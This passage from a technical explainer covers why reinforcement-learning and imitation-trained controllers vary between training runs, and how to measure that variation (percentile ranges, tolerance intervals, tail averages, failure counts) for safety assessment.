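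They separated the two explanations by testing PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. On the simulated humanoid, ordinary TRPO had an average return of 586 and ordinary PPO 806. Removing the additions lowered PPO's return to 674, while adding them to TRPO raised its return to 1,030. On all three main tasks, the additions made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, varied more than 50 design choices across a large number of training runs and found that low-level details could matter as much as the algorithm. A safety assessor who knows only the algorithm's name therefore knows little about how a controller was produced, because two PPO programs can differ more from each other than PPO differs from TRPO.

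The choice of optimiser, the routine that turns error signals into changes to the network's parameters, can also affect consistency. Most PPO code uses Adam. RAdam is a close variant that adjusts its step sizes more cautiously early in training, when there is too little data to set them reliably. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which switching between the two changed the variance of PPO's outcomes by a factor of 2.59, or about 1.6 in standard deviation.

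The test has the unusual strength of showing how far a learned policy falls short of the optimum, because its designers start from a policy and construct a system for which that policy is provably the best. But it measures the spread of results over many artificial systems drawn from a family, so the ratio describes consistency across related tasks, not run-to-run variation on one task. A simulator has to approximate the systems' smooth equations in small time steps, and Ouerdane and colleagues acknowledge that the step size affects what the learner experiences. They also present the optimiser results as a reproduction of quantitative findings, so the ratio should not count as a new result. A smaller variance is an improvement only if the typical policy remains good.

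### What a fixed seed leaves free

Recording the settings, the code and the seed is often not enough to repeat a training run exactly, because the seed controls only the random numbers that the program generates.

Computer arithmetic is one source of the remaining differences. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of smaller calculations that run at the same time, and for some operations the order in which it combines their results depends on which finish first. Two runs on the same machine can therefore differ in the last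 digit of a parameter after the first update.

Parallel training adds larger differences. Many methods collect experience from several simulators at once, and some train on each batch as soon as it arrives. If a busy computer briefly slows one simulator, the learner receives the same experience in a different order, or different experience because the policy has changed in the meantime.

Results can also change with hardware and software versions. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, states that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions, across platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. The frame limit that Hundal and colleagues found is a more drastic example. A change of game library introduced it, and no choice of seed could have compensated for it.

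In *The Impact of Nondeterminism on Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) modified a program that learns Atari games so that every run produced exactly the same policy. They then reintroduced the sources of randomness one at a time, including the graphics processor, the initial weights and the exploratory actions. Individual sources were enough to change performance substantially.

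Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues later studied image recognition in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021). They reported that forcing a graphics processor to give identical results could increase running time by up to 746 per cent, depending on the network and the hardware. Without this constraint, overall accuracy barely changed from run to run, but accuracy on some parts of the data varied much more. If controllers behave similarly, two runs with the same seed could earn nearly equal average returns and still differ in the rare situations where a failure is most likely.

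Exact repeatability helps after an accident because investigators can rebuild the policy and study how training produced it. It does not make the training method robust. A PPO program that produces the same pendulum policy every time it runs with seed 7 can still produce a failing one with seed 8.

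## Why small changes in training become large changes in control

Changing the seed, a hyperparameter or the code first alters individual updates to the policy. Many of these alterations should cancel out over a million training steps. A large difference remains at the end only if training preserves some of them or the machine that the policy controls amplifies their effects.

### Noisy updates

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, use random trials to estimate how to improve a policy. Recht uses a task with no dynamics to show how inaccurate these estimates can be. The controller picks an action u, a list of d numbers, and receives a penalty equal to its squared length, ‖u‖², so the best action is zero.

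The method draws each action at random around a centre ϑ, which is all it has to learn. So u = ϑ + ω, where every entry of ω is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The average cost is ‖ϑ‖² + σ²d, and its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is 2ϑ. But the method sees only the cost of the actions it tries. It therefore multiplies each cost by the random change that led to it:

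g = ‖ϑ + ω‖² ω / σ²,

and moves ϑ a small step in the opposite direction. This estimate is correct on average. The squared length expands to ‖ϑ‖² + 2ϑ·ω + ‖ω‖². After multiplication by ω, the first and last terms average to zero because positive and negative draws cancel, and the middle term leaves 2σ²ϑ, which becomes 2ϑ after division by σ².

A single estimate can still be far off. The squared length of ω is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so ω is about σ√d long. The length of g is then about

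(‖ϑ‖² + σ²d) × σ√d / σ² = ‖ϑ‖² √d / σ + σ d^1.5.

(Recht omits the square on ‖ϑ‖, apparently by mistake.) The last term remains even at ϑ = 0, where the true gradient is zero and no improvement is possible.

Suppose that ϑ has length 1 and σ is 0.1, so that the true gradient has length 2. A typical estimate has length 10 if the action is a single number and about 200 if it has a hundred entries. Averaging n estimates divides the error by √n, so reducing the error to the size of the true gradient takes about 25 trials for a single number and about 10,000 for a hundred entries.

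Adding a constant c to every cost does not change which action is best, but it adds cω/σ² to the estimate. This term also averages zero and has length about c√d/σ. In the hundred-dimensional case, a constant of 100 adds noise of length 10,000 to an estimate whose useful part has length 2. Recht estimates that subtracting a million from rewards between 0 and 1 would slow learning by a factor of a million. Plain averaging would slow down even more, because the number of trials needed grows with the square of the noise.

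Many policy gradient programs subtract the average of past rewards before each update. Recht tried to train a two-parameter controller with policy gradient to push a unit mass to a target, and could not get it to converge without this subtraction and a more elaborate optimiser. Even with both, it needed thousands of times as many samples as a method that first estimated the dynamics.

Augmented Random Search compares the scores of opposite changes, so a constant offset cancels out. Its results still varied widely with the seed, so offsets cannot be the main cause of run-to-run variation. Noise alone also does not explain why some runs never recover. The cost in Recht's example is shaped like a bowl, so any run that takes small enough steps will eventually end up near the bottom. On other tasks, the shape of the cost is itself a problem. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization*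 (2018) describes experiments in a small grid world where optimisation was difficult even though the program could compute the exact gradient, with no sampling noise.

### How early differences persist

A reinforcement learner's policy determines which states it visits and which rewards it receives, so a bad update also changes the data it learns from next. In supervised learning, the next batch of examples is the same whether the last update was good or bad. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, describe this dependence of data on policy as a closed loop, in which chance events in the simulator affect the data for the next update, and the update changes which states the policy visits afterwards.

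The pendulum task shows how such a loop can divide runs into two groups. A run that happens to swing the pole near the top gets its first reward, learns to repeat the swing, and so reaches the top more often and collects more data about balancing. A run that never does so gets no reward and does not improve. If random exploration has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the top in any episode, and exploration has ended after 1,200 episodes, the chance that a run never gets a reward is 0.999 to the power 1,200, or about 30 per cent. These numbers are invented to match the failure share that Tanaka and Mahmood measured, but they show that runs with identical prospects at the start can end in two groups with almost nothing in between.

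MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, has the same structure. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms, reports the returns of one rewritten algorithm on ten seeds. Eight runs solved the task, with returns between -121 and -154. The other two scored -200, the score for never getting out. The original algorithm scored -200 on all ten seeds.

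If the loop is holding a failed run back, more training of the same kind should not help much. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) reports a test of this on a simulated two-armed space robot. PPO brought both hands within 5 centimetres of their targets in about half of its episodes but rarely completed the task. One run levelled off at a success rate of 15 to 22 per cent after four times the normal amount of training. Another configuration, the best at that length, reached only 1 per cent after 12.5 times the normal amount. Each of these tests used a single seed, and a run can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to its data.

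Robots controlled by language-model agents, which learn by saving notes and programs instead of adjusting a network, provide a more direct record of an early accident. In *SEAR* (2026), one agent had to write its own program for detecting whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts, of which three had failed, and in all three the object had not moved. The detector later reported 699 successes, of which 91 per cent were false. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the detector reported success, 637 attempts ended without another grasp. Every later session inherited the detector, and the run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two other runs with the same set-up. The record shows each step from the small sample to the bad controller, but not how often gradient-trained policies fail in this way.

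*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) provides the best evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which a run's first experiences determine whether it succeeds. Bjorck and colleagues trained controllers from camera images on the five tasks with the greatest relative variation, using 40 seeds for each task. On the walker task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those learned nothing in the next 500 either. They also trained pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same initial experience but independent randomness afterwards. If the first experiences determined the outcome, the two runs in a pair should succeed or fail together, but their scores had almost no correlation. There were only ten pairs per task, but the result makes it unlikely that a run's first random movements determine whether it fails.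 A difference that arises a little later could still persist.

Bjorck and colleagues found that training can also stall because of the network itself. The network keeps motor commands between -1 and 1 by passing its output through the tanh function, whose slope falls from 1 when the command is 0 to 0.002 when the command is 0.999. In failed runs, the average command stayed close to full strength throughout training, so the updates to the policy were tiny. Most runs started in this saturated state but escaped from it. A combination of changes, including one that kept the network's outputs small, cut the standard deviation by a factor of more than three across 21 tasks, which is good evidence that saturation was a cause of failure and not just a symptom.

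These explanations are compatible. A policy that always pushes at full strength also collects poor data, and training on poor data does little to reduce how hard it pushes. Under either explanation, a failed run may look unchanged for a long time, and letting it continue is a poor test of whether it will recover.

### Two gains and a short test

Even a small difference between two finished policies can matter a great deal once they control a machine. Consider a system whose state x is its distance from a target. Without control, the distance grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller measures x and applies u = -kx, where k is the gain, so

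next x = 1.2x + u = (1.2 - k)x.

The controller stabilises the system if 1.2 - k lies between -1 and 1, which for small gains means k must exceed 0.2. Suppose one training run ends at k = 0.25 and another at k = 0.15.

| | k = 0.25 | k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier per step | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Distance after 10 steps, as a multiple of the start | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| Distance after 100 steps, as a multiple of the start | 0.006 | about 131 |

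After ten steps, one controller looks good and the other mediocre. Suppose we judge them by the sum of the squared distances, where smaller is better, and start at distance 1. Over the first ten states, the sum is 6.6 with the higher gain and 16.1 with the lower. Over a hundred states, the sums are about 10 and 169,000. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, these tests last a fifth of a second and two seconds.

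A test that accepts any controller that stays within twice its starting distance would pass both controllers after ten steps, because the one with the lower gain first exceeds this limit at step 15. Varying the starting position makes a short test even less informative. If the bad controller starts at 0.3 and the good one at 1, they end ten steps later at 0.49 and 0.60, and the bad one appears closer to the target.

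Short episodes can distort training as well as the final test. For the unit-mass task, Recht trained controllers on ten-step simulations, although they were meant to run indefinitely. In his data centre example, the temperature rises by about 2.4 per cent per step without cooling, or only 27 per cent after ten steps. On such short episodes, a policy that stops this growth scores little better than one that doesn't.

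A longer test catches slower growth but never all of it. With a gain of 0.199, the multiplier is 1.001 and the distance takes 693 steps to double. An engineer who knows the equation can check the multiplier directly and see how close it is to the limit. The equivalent calculation is much harder for a neural network controlling a complicated machine, and engineers often have only test episodes to rely on. These should at least last long enough for a slow drift to exceed the differences between starting positions.

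### When the return has no slope

In the linear example, the return has one sharp edge, at k = 0.2. If the system is chaotic, the return can change sharply everywhere. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) analyses how this affects the return landscape, which is the return as a function of the policy's parameters. Policy gradient methods assume that this landscape has a slope to follow.

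The argument compares two rates. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ apart are roughly δe^(λt) apart after t steps, where λ, the maximal Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of separation. Many algorithms discount future rewards or costs by multiplying those at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

Let 1 be the greatest distance that the limits of the machine's motion allow. The trajectories are that far apart after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps, and from then on they have little in common. The discount at that moment is γ^T, which equals

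δ^p, with p = -log γ / λ.

A change of size δ can therefore alter the discounted total by an amount proportional to δ^p. If p is at least 1, the effect shrinks at least as fast as the change, and the landscape is well behaved. If p is below 1, the effect shrinks more slowly than the change, so the ratio of effect to change grows without limit as the change gets smaller, and there is no slope to estimate. The same holds for a small change to the policy's parameters, because it sends the machine to a slightly different state after the first step.

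For example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, p is about 0.1, so changing a parameter by one millionth could alter the discounted return by around a quarter of the greatest possible difference. With γ = 0.8, discounting shrinks later differences faster than the trajectories separate, and the problem disappears, but the algorithm then nearly ignores anything more than about twenty steps ahead.

This is a worst case. Wang and colleagues proved that the effect is at most of order δ^p and gave an example that reaches this bound. A cost that barely distinguishes between the two trajectories would produce a smoother landscape.

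They then tested for roughness by adding random noise of different sizes to a policy's parameters and measuring how the variance of the return changed. On a smooth landscape, halving the noise should divide the variance by four. The inverted pendulum behaved almost exactly like this. The acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, had an estimated exponent of only 0.43, so halving a parameter change reduced its effect by only about a quarter. Hopper was smooth with γ = 0.8, began to show roughness at 0.9, and had no visible slope at 0.99, a common setting.

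The roughness of a task's landscape is not closely related to how much results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues found a smooth landscape for the pendulum, yet many PPO runs on the swing-up task fail. Their cost changes with every movement of the pole, so the swing-up task's lack of early reward is a better explanation for those failures. They found a rough landscape for Hopper, but three runs of a PPO-based method on that task in *RLDISCOVER* had final returns within 4 per cent of each other.

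One reason may be that training uses random actions, which average the return over many nearby trajectories. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains how this averaging smooths a fractal landscape enough for policy gradients to find good solutions. But it can also smooth away a good region that is small.

Small changes can have large effects even when episodes have limited length. The return over a finite episode is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable, as Wang and colleagues note, but it can still be extremely steep. With λ = 0.1, a small difference grows about 22,000-fold over a hundred steps. Legged robots also do not have differentiable dynamics, because the forces on a foot change abruptly when it touches the ground. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that many simulators add sudden jumps by ending the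 episode when the robot falls. A tiny change that causes a fall then removes all the reward that would have followed.

### Neighbouring policies with different returns

Wang and colleagues sampled their initial parameters at random, but trained policies could lie in regions where small parameter changes affect return less. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, examined 600 trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot, taken from 20 training runs each of PPO, SAC and TD3, a relative of DDPG. They tried 1,000 alternative single updates on each policy, computed from different batches of data, and measured the return after each update. The simulator and policies were deterministic during these measurements, so any difference in return came from the update.

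Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how robust they were to an update. For many, up to about 10 per cent of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Rahn and colleagues show two Hopper policies with similar returns. One hops upright and keeps a steady return after almost any update. The other leans into a curved gait that is sometimes faster, but many updates make it fall.

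The failures were sudden. On the two-legged walker, the successful and failing versions moved in nearly the same way and collected reward at the same rate until the failing one took a wrong step and fell. Half-Cheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, but it got stuck in a position that gave almost no reward and only sometimes recovered. The update pushed a gait that was already close to failure past the point where it could correct itself, without making the gait worse overall. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore get a working controller or a failing one, depending on the last batch of data.

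Rahn and colleagues also found signs of the persistence described earlier. They mixed the parameters of pairs of policies in different proportions, for example 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other, and tested the resulting policies. Mixtures of two policies from the same run usually worked, even when the two were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. When the policies came from different runs, the return often collapsed at some of the proportions tested. The researchers suggest that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours. However, two networks can produce the same behaviour with their internal units in a different order, and mixing those would also fail.

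The problem persists, at least for PPO. Jabs and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with PPO on four simulated bodies, using ten seeds for each. After a single update, the standard deviation of the return was about 106 for the four-legged robot, 234 for Hopper, 265 for Half-Cheetah and 799 for the two-legged walker.

One proposed explanation is that updates go wrong when the critic, the network that predicts future reward, doesn't track changes in the real return. The walker fits this explanation, with the largest spread and the weakest correlation between predicted and real returns (0.20). But Half-Cheetah had the strongest correlation (0.74) and still had a larger spread than Hopper or the four-legged robot. With only four bodies, whose returns have different scales, these results can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

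Other measurements suggest less sensitivity. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps the returns of policies near those trained with PPO and SAC and finds smooth, almost spherical peaks. Each point on those maps is an average over ten episodes, which can hide an occasional fall. When Bjorck and colleagues replaced a growing share of a trained walker's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually. But random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, while a changed parameter repeats the same error every time the walker returns to the same position. A controller can therefore tolerate random actions and still fail when its parameters change.

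### How small copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning removes most of the causes described so far. The policy learns from fixed recordings of an expert, so it can't influence its own training data. The loss measures the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, and is much easier to optimise than a return. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that the resulting controllers can still be erratic.

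The experiment was designed to make copying as easy as possible. The expert was a neural network trained with SAC, and the imitator used the same kind of network. The imitator learned from 1,000 recordings of the expert, each 1,000 steps long, in simulations without random disturbances. On the two-legged walker, the loss on unseen recordings fell smoothly during training. But the policy's return when it controlled the walker rose and fell throughout, sometimes sharply from one update to the next.

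The two-gain example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert uses k = 0.20, which keeps the state constant. In recordings with x = 1, the expert's action is always -0.20. A copy with k = 0.25 outputs -0.25, and a copy with k = 0.15 outputs -0.15. Both are off by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025, so behaviour cloning rates them equally. After 100 steps in control, the first copy has brought the state down to 0.006 and the second has let it grow to 131. This difference doesn't show up in the recordings because the expert never visited the states that the second copy reaches.

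Block and colleagues prove a general result of this form. They construct a system in which copying errors of relative size δ produce a total loss of at most order Hδ² over H steps, while the lost return can grow like H(e^(Hδ) - 1). With δ = 0.05 and H = 100, Hδ² is 0.25 and H(e^(Hδ) - 1) is about 14,700. Some errors of the same size do no harm, as in the copy whose gain is too high.

Training keeps moving between the harmful and the harmless errors. Each update uses a small random batch of recordings, so the parameters keep fluctuating around the best copy. In the example, k might be 0.21 after one update and 0.18 after the next. The loss is almost the same for both, but only one of these controllers is stable. Block and colleagues call this effect gradient variance amplification.

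To rule out a lack of data, Block and colleagues gave the imitator new recordings at every step, in effect an unlimited supply, and the swings persisted. Changing the network's size or type did not remove them, nor did the usual techniques against overfitting. The swings shrank only when the researchers reduced the noise in the updates, for instance by using much larger batches or averaging the parameters over many updates. This pattern, across 278 variations of the training method, is strong evidence that the noise causes the swings.

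The loss is therefore also a poor guide for choosing a policy. If a hundred saved versions have nearly identical losses, an engineer can tell which ones will fall over only by letting each control the machine or a good simulation of it. Two seeds produce different jitter, so the same mechanism could explain part of the difference between seeds in the driving models of Codevilla and colleagues, although nobody has shown this.

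The amplification varies in strength. Block and colleagues saw milder swings with the simulated humanoid than with the walker, even though the humanoid has many more joints. In a separate check, the effect was harmless for a quadcopter simulated in two dimensions, but less so for diffusion models that learned to push an object across a table. It also seemed weaker in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, and in small trials where the imitator learned from a wider range of states.

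The expert's closeness to instability probably explains part of this. If the expert in the example used k = 0.70, the state would halve at every step. Copies with gains of 0.65 and 0.75 would multiply the state by 0.55 and 0.45 at each step, bringing it to the target within a few steps. The copying error is the same 0.05 as before, but the expert's larger stability margin makes it harmless.

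## Measuring sensitivity and deciding how many runs are enough

Papers on reinforcement learning usually report an average return with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. An engineer who is about to use the policy from a single run needs to know how much the runs differ from one another, which the interval does not show.

Consider an invented set of 20 pendulum runs with the failure share that Tanaka and Mahmood found. Six runs failed with a return of 0. The other fourteen scored 820, 825, 830, 835, 840, 845, 850, 850, 855, 860, 865, 870, 875 and 880. The average is 595 and the standard deviation, s, is 400. The usual confidence interval for the average of n runs is

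average ± t × s / √n,

where t is about 2.1 for 20 runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Here it extends from 408 to 782. If the engineers trained 2,000 controllers and got the same mix of results, it would narrow to between 578 and 612. Yet 30 per cent of the runs would still have failed, and no run would have scored within 200 points of the interval.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to report a confidence interval if they care about average performance and a measure of spread if they care about how each trained controller behaves.

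The standard deviation is a poor measure of spread when results have two peaks. In the example, the average plus or minus one standard deviation covers 195 to 995, which excludes all six failures. Tanaka and Mahmood saw the same thing in their hundred real pendulum runs. A normal distribution with the example's average and standard deviation would put 16 per cent of runs below 195, about half the true share, and more than half between 195 and 800, where there are none.

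### Percentile ranges and tolerance intervals

Percentiles do not depend on the shape of the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore propose measuring run-to-run variation by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, P5 and P95, as a share of the possible score:

IPR-90 = (P95 - P5) / (M - m).

M and m are the highest and lowest possible returns, or the highest and lowest observed if the limits are unknown. With 20 runs, P5 is the lowest score and P95 the second highest, so the example gives (875 - 0) / 1,000, or 87.5 per cent. For the fourteen successful runs alone, the figure is 5.5 per cent. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5 per cent as a reasonable rule of thumb because none of their image-recognition systems exceeded it. All four continuous-control algorithms they compared averaged more than 5 per cent.

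IPR-90 can change abruptly when the failure share crosses 5 per cent. If 4 of 100 runs fail and the rest score between 820 and 880, the fifth-lowest run is a success and IPR-90 is about 6 per cent. With six failures, it jumps to about 87 per cent and stays above 80 per cent until nearly all the runs fail. An engineer therefore needs the failure share as well. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that they have no theoretical reason for choosing the central 90 per cent, and that percentiles from few runs are inaccurate.

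A tolerance interval allows for that inaccuracy. Patterson and colleagues define it as a range that contains at least a share β of future runs, with an error rate of α. To construct it, researchers take the percentiles of their sample and widen the range by an amount that depends on the number of runs. The widest range available without assumptions about the distribution extends from the lowest score to the highest. By a standard result, the confidence that this range contains at least a share β of future runs is

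1 - nβ^(n-1) + (n-1)β^n.

The results of the 20 pendulum runs range from 0 to 880. An engineer can be only 61 per cent confident that this range will contain at least 90 per cent of future results, and would need 46 runs to be 95 per cent confident of the same coverage. With 20 runs, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the range will contain at least about 78 per cent of future results.

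A tolerance interval reflects the uncertainty of small samples better than IPR-90 does, but it also allows a share of runs to fall outside it. If that share is 10 per cent, those runs could be disastrous and the claim would still be true. The interval also extends to 0 whether six runs failed or only one, so it shows how bad a run can be but not how often runs fail.

### Averages of the worst runs

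A third approach is to average only the worst results. Chan and colleagues borrowed the measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)].

VaR_α is the value below which a share α of the results fall, so the formula gives the average of the worst share α. In the pendulum example, the worst 10 per cent are two failed runs, which average 0. The worst half are the six failures and the four lowest successes, which average 331. Unlike a percentile, this average reflects how bad the results beyond the cut-off are. But an estimate for the worst 5 per cent uses only one run out of 20, or five out of 100.

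Chan and colleagues apply the formula to the final scores of many training runs, which gives the expected performance of the worst runs. They also apply it to repeated episodes of one fixed policy, which gives the expected performance of its worst episodes. A third use is on drawdown, which is how far a run's current score lies below its earlier peak. A run that reaches 850, falls to 300 and recovers has a drawdown of 550 at its lowest point, although its final score looks normal. Drawdown matters most for controllers that learn while they operate.

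Engineers can't assume that a policy will perform steadily just because its training method gives similar results each time. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated bodies, then ran each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns during training, and SAC was more reliable than TD3 by every measure taken during training. But the finished policies from both algorithms were relatively unreliable.

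*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes one benefit of consistent training as needing fewer runs to find the best controllers. A team that only wants one good policy has to search more when results vary between runs, but a safety assessor is concerned that the search might select a bad policy that looks good.

Other popular summaries deliberately discard the worst runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They designed it to compare algorithms across many tasks with few runs, and to be less easily distorted by one unusual game. In the pendulum example, the interquartile mean is 755 because it leaves out five of the six failures. If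 only five runs had failed, it would have left out all of them.

Patterson and colleagues warn against using the interquartile mean to hide an algorithm's failures. They repeatedly trained the deep Q-network (DQN), an early algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of actions, on simple tasks and saw rare catastrophic results on nearly every task. Some of the simulated lunar landers flew away and never came back. On a task with a cliff, a few policies learned to jump off it every time.

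### Measures for hyperparameters

The measures so far describe runs with the same settings. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measure how much an algorithm depends on being retuned for each task.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so they first convert the average return p of setting h on task e into a score:

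Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) - p5(e)) / (p95(e) - p5(e)).

Here p5 and p95 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of everything they observed on that task. Sensitivity is then

Φ = average over tasks of [best Γ on each task] - best over settings of [average Γ across tasks].

The first term is the score when each task is tuned separately, and the second is the score of the best single setting used for all tasks. A hypothetical example has two tasks and three settings.

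| Setting | Pendulum | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Tuning each task separately selects setting A for the pendulum and B for the walker, with an average score of 0.95. The best single setting for both tasks is C, which averages 0.75. Sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues also define effective hyperparameter dimensionality as the smallest number of hyperparameters that engineers must retune for each task to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score, leaving the rest at their best-compromise values. In the example, the threshold is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If A, B and C differ only in their learning rates, retuning that one setting is enough and the effective dimensionality is 1. If B also needs a different network size, and no other combination reaches the threshold, it is 2. Two algorithms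 can have the same sensitivity even though one needs a single adjustment and the other needs several that interact.

By the first measure, none of six PPO variants with different kinds of rescaling both raised PPO's tuned score and lowered its sensitivity. Ranking algorithms by tuned score alone can therefore favour those that depend more on tuning.

Both measures are useful to a team that plans to reuse a training method, but they are less useful for safety. Sensitivity depends on which tasks are in the set, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge, and someone could make an algorithm look better by adding tasks on which every setting works. Sensitivity also compares performance across tasks rather than across nearby settings. If an algorithm works only at a learning rate of exactly 0.0003, but does so on every task, Φ is zero, even though mistyping the learning rate would produce a failing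 controller.

Adkins and colleagues excluded any hyperparameter setting for which more than 10 per cent of an algorithm's runs diverged, meaning that the numbers in training grew out of control. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. This was reasonable for comparing tuned performance, since divergence occurred near the extremes of a very wide search. For a safety assessment, however, the diverged runs are the most important. Patterson and colleagues list discarding or replacing such runs among the common errors in the field.

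### Failures that the scores do not show

All the measures that compare training runs reduce each run to one number, usually an average return, which can hide a rare failure. Suppose one run's policy scores 850 in 99 episodes out of 100 and drops the pole in the other, scoring 0. Its average of 841.5 is indistinguishable from the scores of the successful runs. Percentiles and tail averages across runs can't reveal this failure, no matter how many runs there are.

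Chan and colleagues' tail average over a fixed policy's episodes could reveal a rare failure only if it happens during the test. With their 30 episodes, a policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes shows no failure in 74 per cent of tests (0.99^30 = 0.74).

The return may also fail to measure harm. A policy that overheats the pendulum's motor or swings the weight through a space where someone is standing can still score 850. Engineers can apply the same formulas to a measure of harm, such as motor temperature or distance to the nearest person. Where high values are dangerous, as with temperature, they should average the upper tail instead of the lower. They should also record the worst value in each episode, because a single violent movement could barely change an average over 1,000 steps.

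### Counting runs

For a safety decision, defining failure in advance and counting the runs that fail is often simpler. A pendulum run might count as failed if its final policy has an average return below 800 or exceeds a temperature limit in any of 1,000 test episodes. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 - p)^n.

If a method fails in 30 per cent of runs, a team that does five runs has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7^5) of seeing no failures. With ten runs, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

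Rarer failures are much easier to miss. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, where about 5 per cent of runs did very badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures. For one such set, several standard methods gave confidence intervals that did not contain the true average, which they had estimated from 250 runs. They found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately in this case. But 30 runs still have about a 21 per cent chance of including no failures, so detecting rare failures may take more runs than estimating the average.

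The same formula gives the number of runs needed to support a claim about the failure share. If the true share were 5 per cent or more, 59 runs would all succeed with a probability of at most 0.95^59, which is just under 5 per cent. A clean record of 59 runs therefore supports a failure share below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The general rule is

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 - p),

or roughly 3 divided by p. One failure doesn't make the test useless, but it increases the number of runs required.

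| Claim about the failure share | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Claiming with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in less than one run in a thousand requires 2,995 runs without a failure. Before starting, engineers also have to choose how many runs to do and how many failures to accept. If they keep adding runs until the results look good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds. If they change the code after a failure, they have a new training method and have to start the count again.

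Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers commonly used three to ten runs per task, but that reliable comparisons of median scores on one set of 26 Atari games took about 50 or 100. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained four algorithms 250 times for every task and setting, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On the acrobot task, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 47 per cent of the time with three runs per setting, 22 per cent with 30 and 1 per cent with 100. On a task where a cart balances a pole, ten runs were enough. These numbers apply to ranking algorithms by their averages, and no fixed number of runs is enough for every purpose. Even when the ranking is correct, the best algorithm may still fail too often.

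### What the count assumes

The calculation treats each run as an independent draw from the same training method. Independence requires different seeds, but they may not be enough. If 59 runs all start from the same partly trained network, they share any weakness in that network. If they all copy the same demonstrations, the result applies only to controllers trained on those demonstrations, and a different share of runs might fail with a second set. All 59 also use the same simulator, so an error in its model of friction could make every policy fail on the real machine even if none failed in simulation.

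The seeds must also be new, because a team may have chosen settings that happen to suit its first seeds, as Mania and colleagues probably did with their two-legged walker. Patterson and colleagues repeated a DQN tuning experiment 1,000 times. In about 96 per cent of the repetitions, the runs used to choose the best setting gave too high an estimate of its average performance. The setting with the best score usually owes part of that score to luck, so the runs used to choose it cannot count towards the 59.

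Even with independent runs and new seeds, the result bounds how often the method produces a bad policy, not how often a particular policy will fail in use. A policy can be much better or worse than its method's record suggests. For example, after 59 good runs, the 60th could still produce a bad policy. To estimate one policy's failure rate, engineers have to count failures across that policy's episodes rather than across training runs.

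### Varying settings and seeds together

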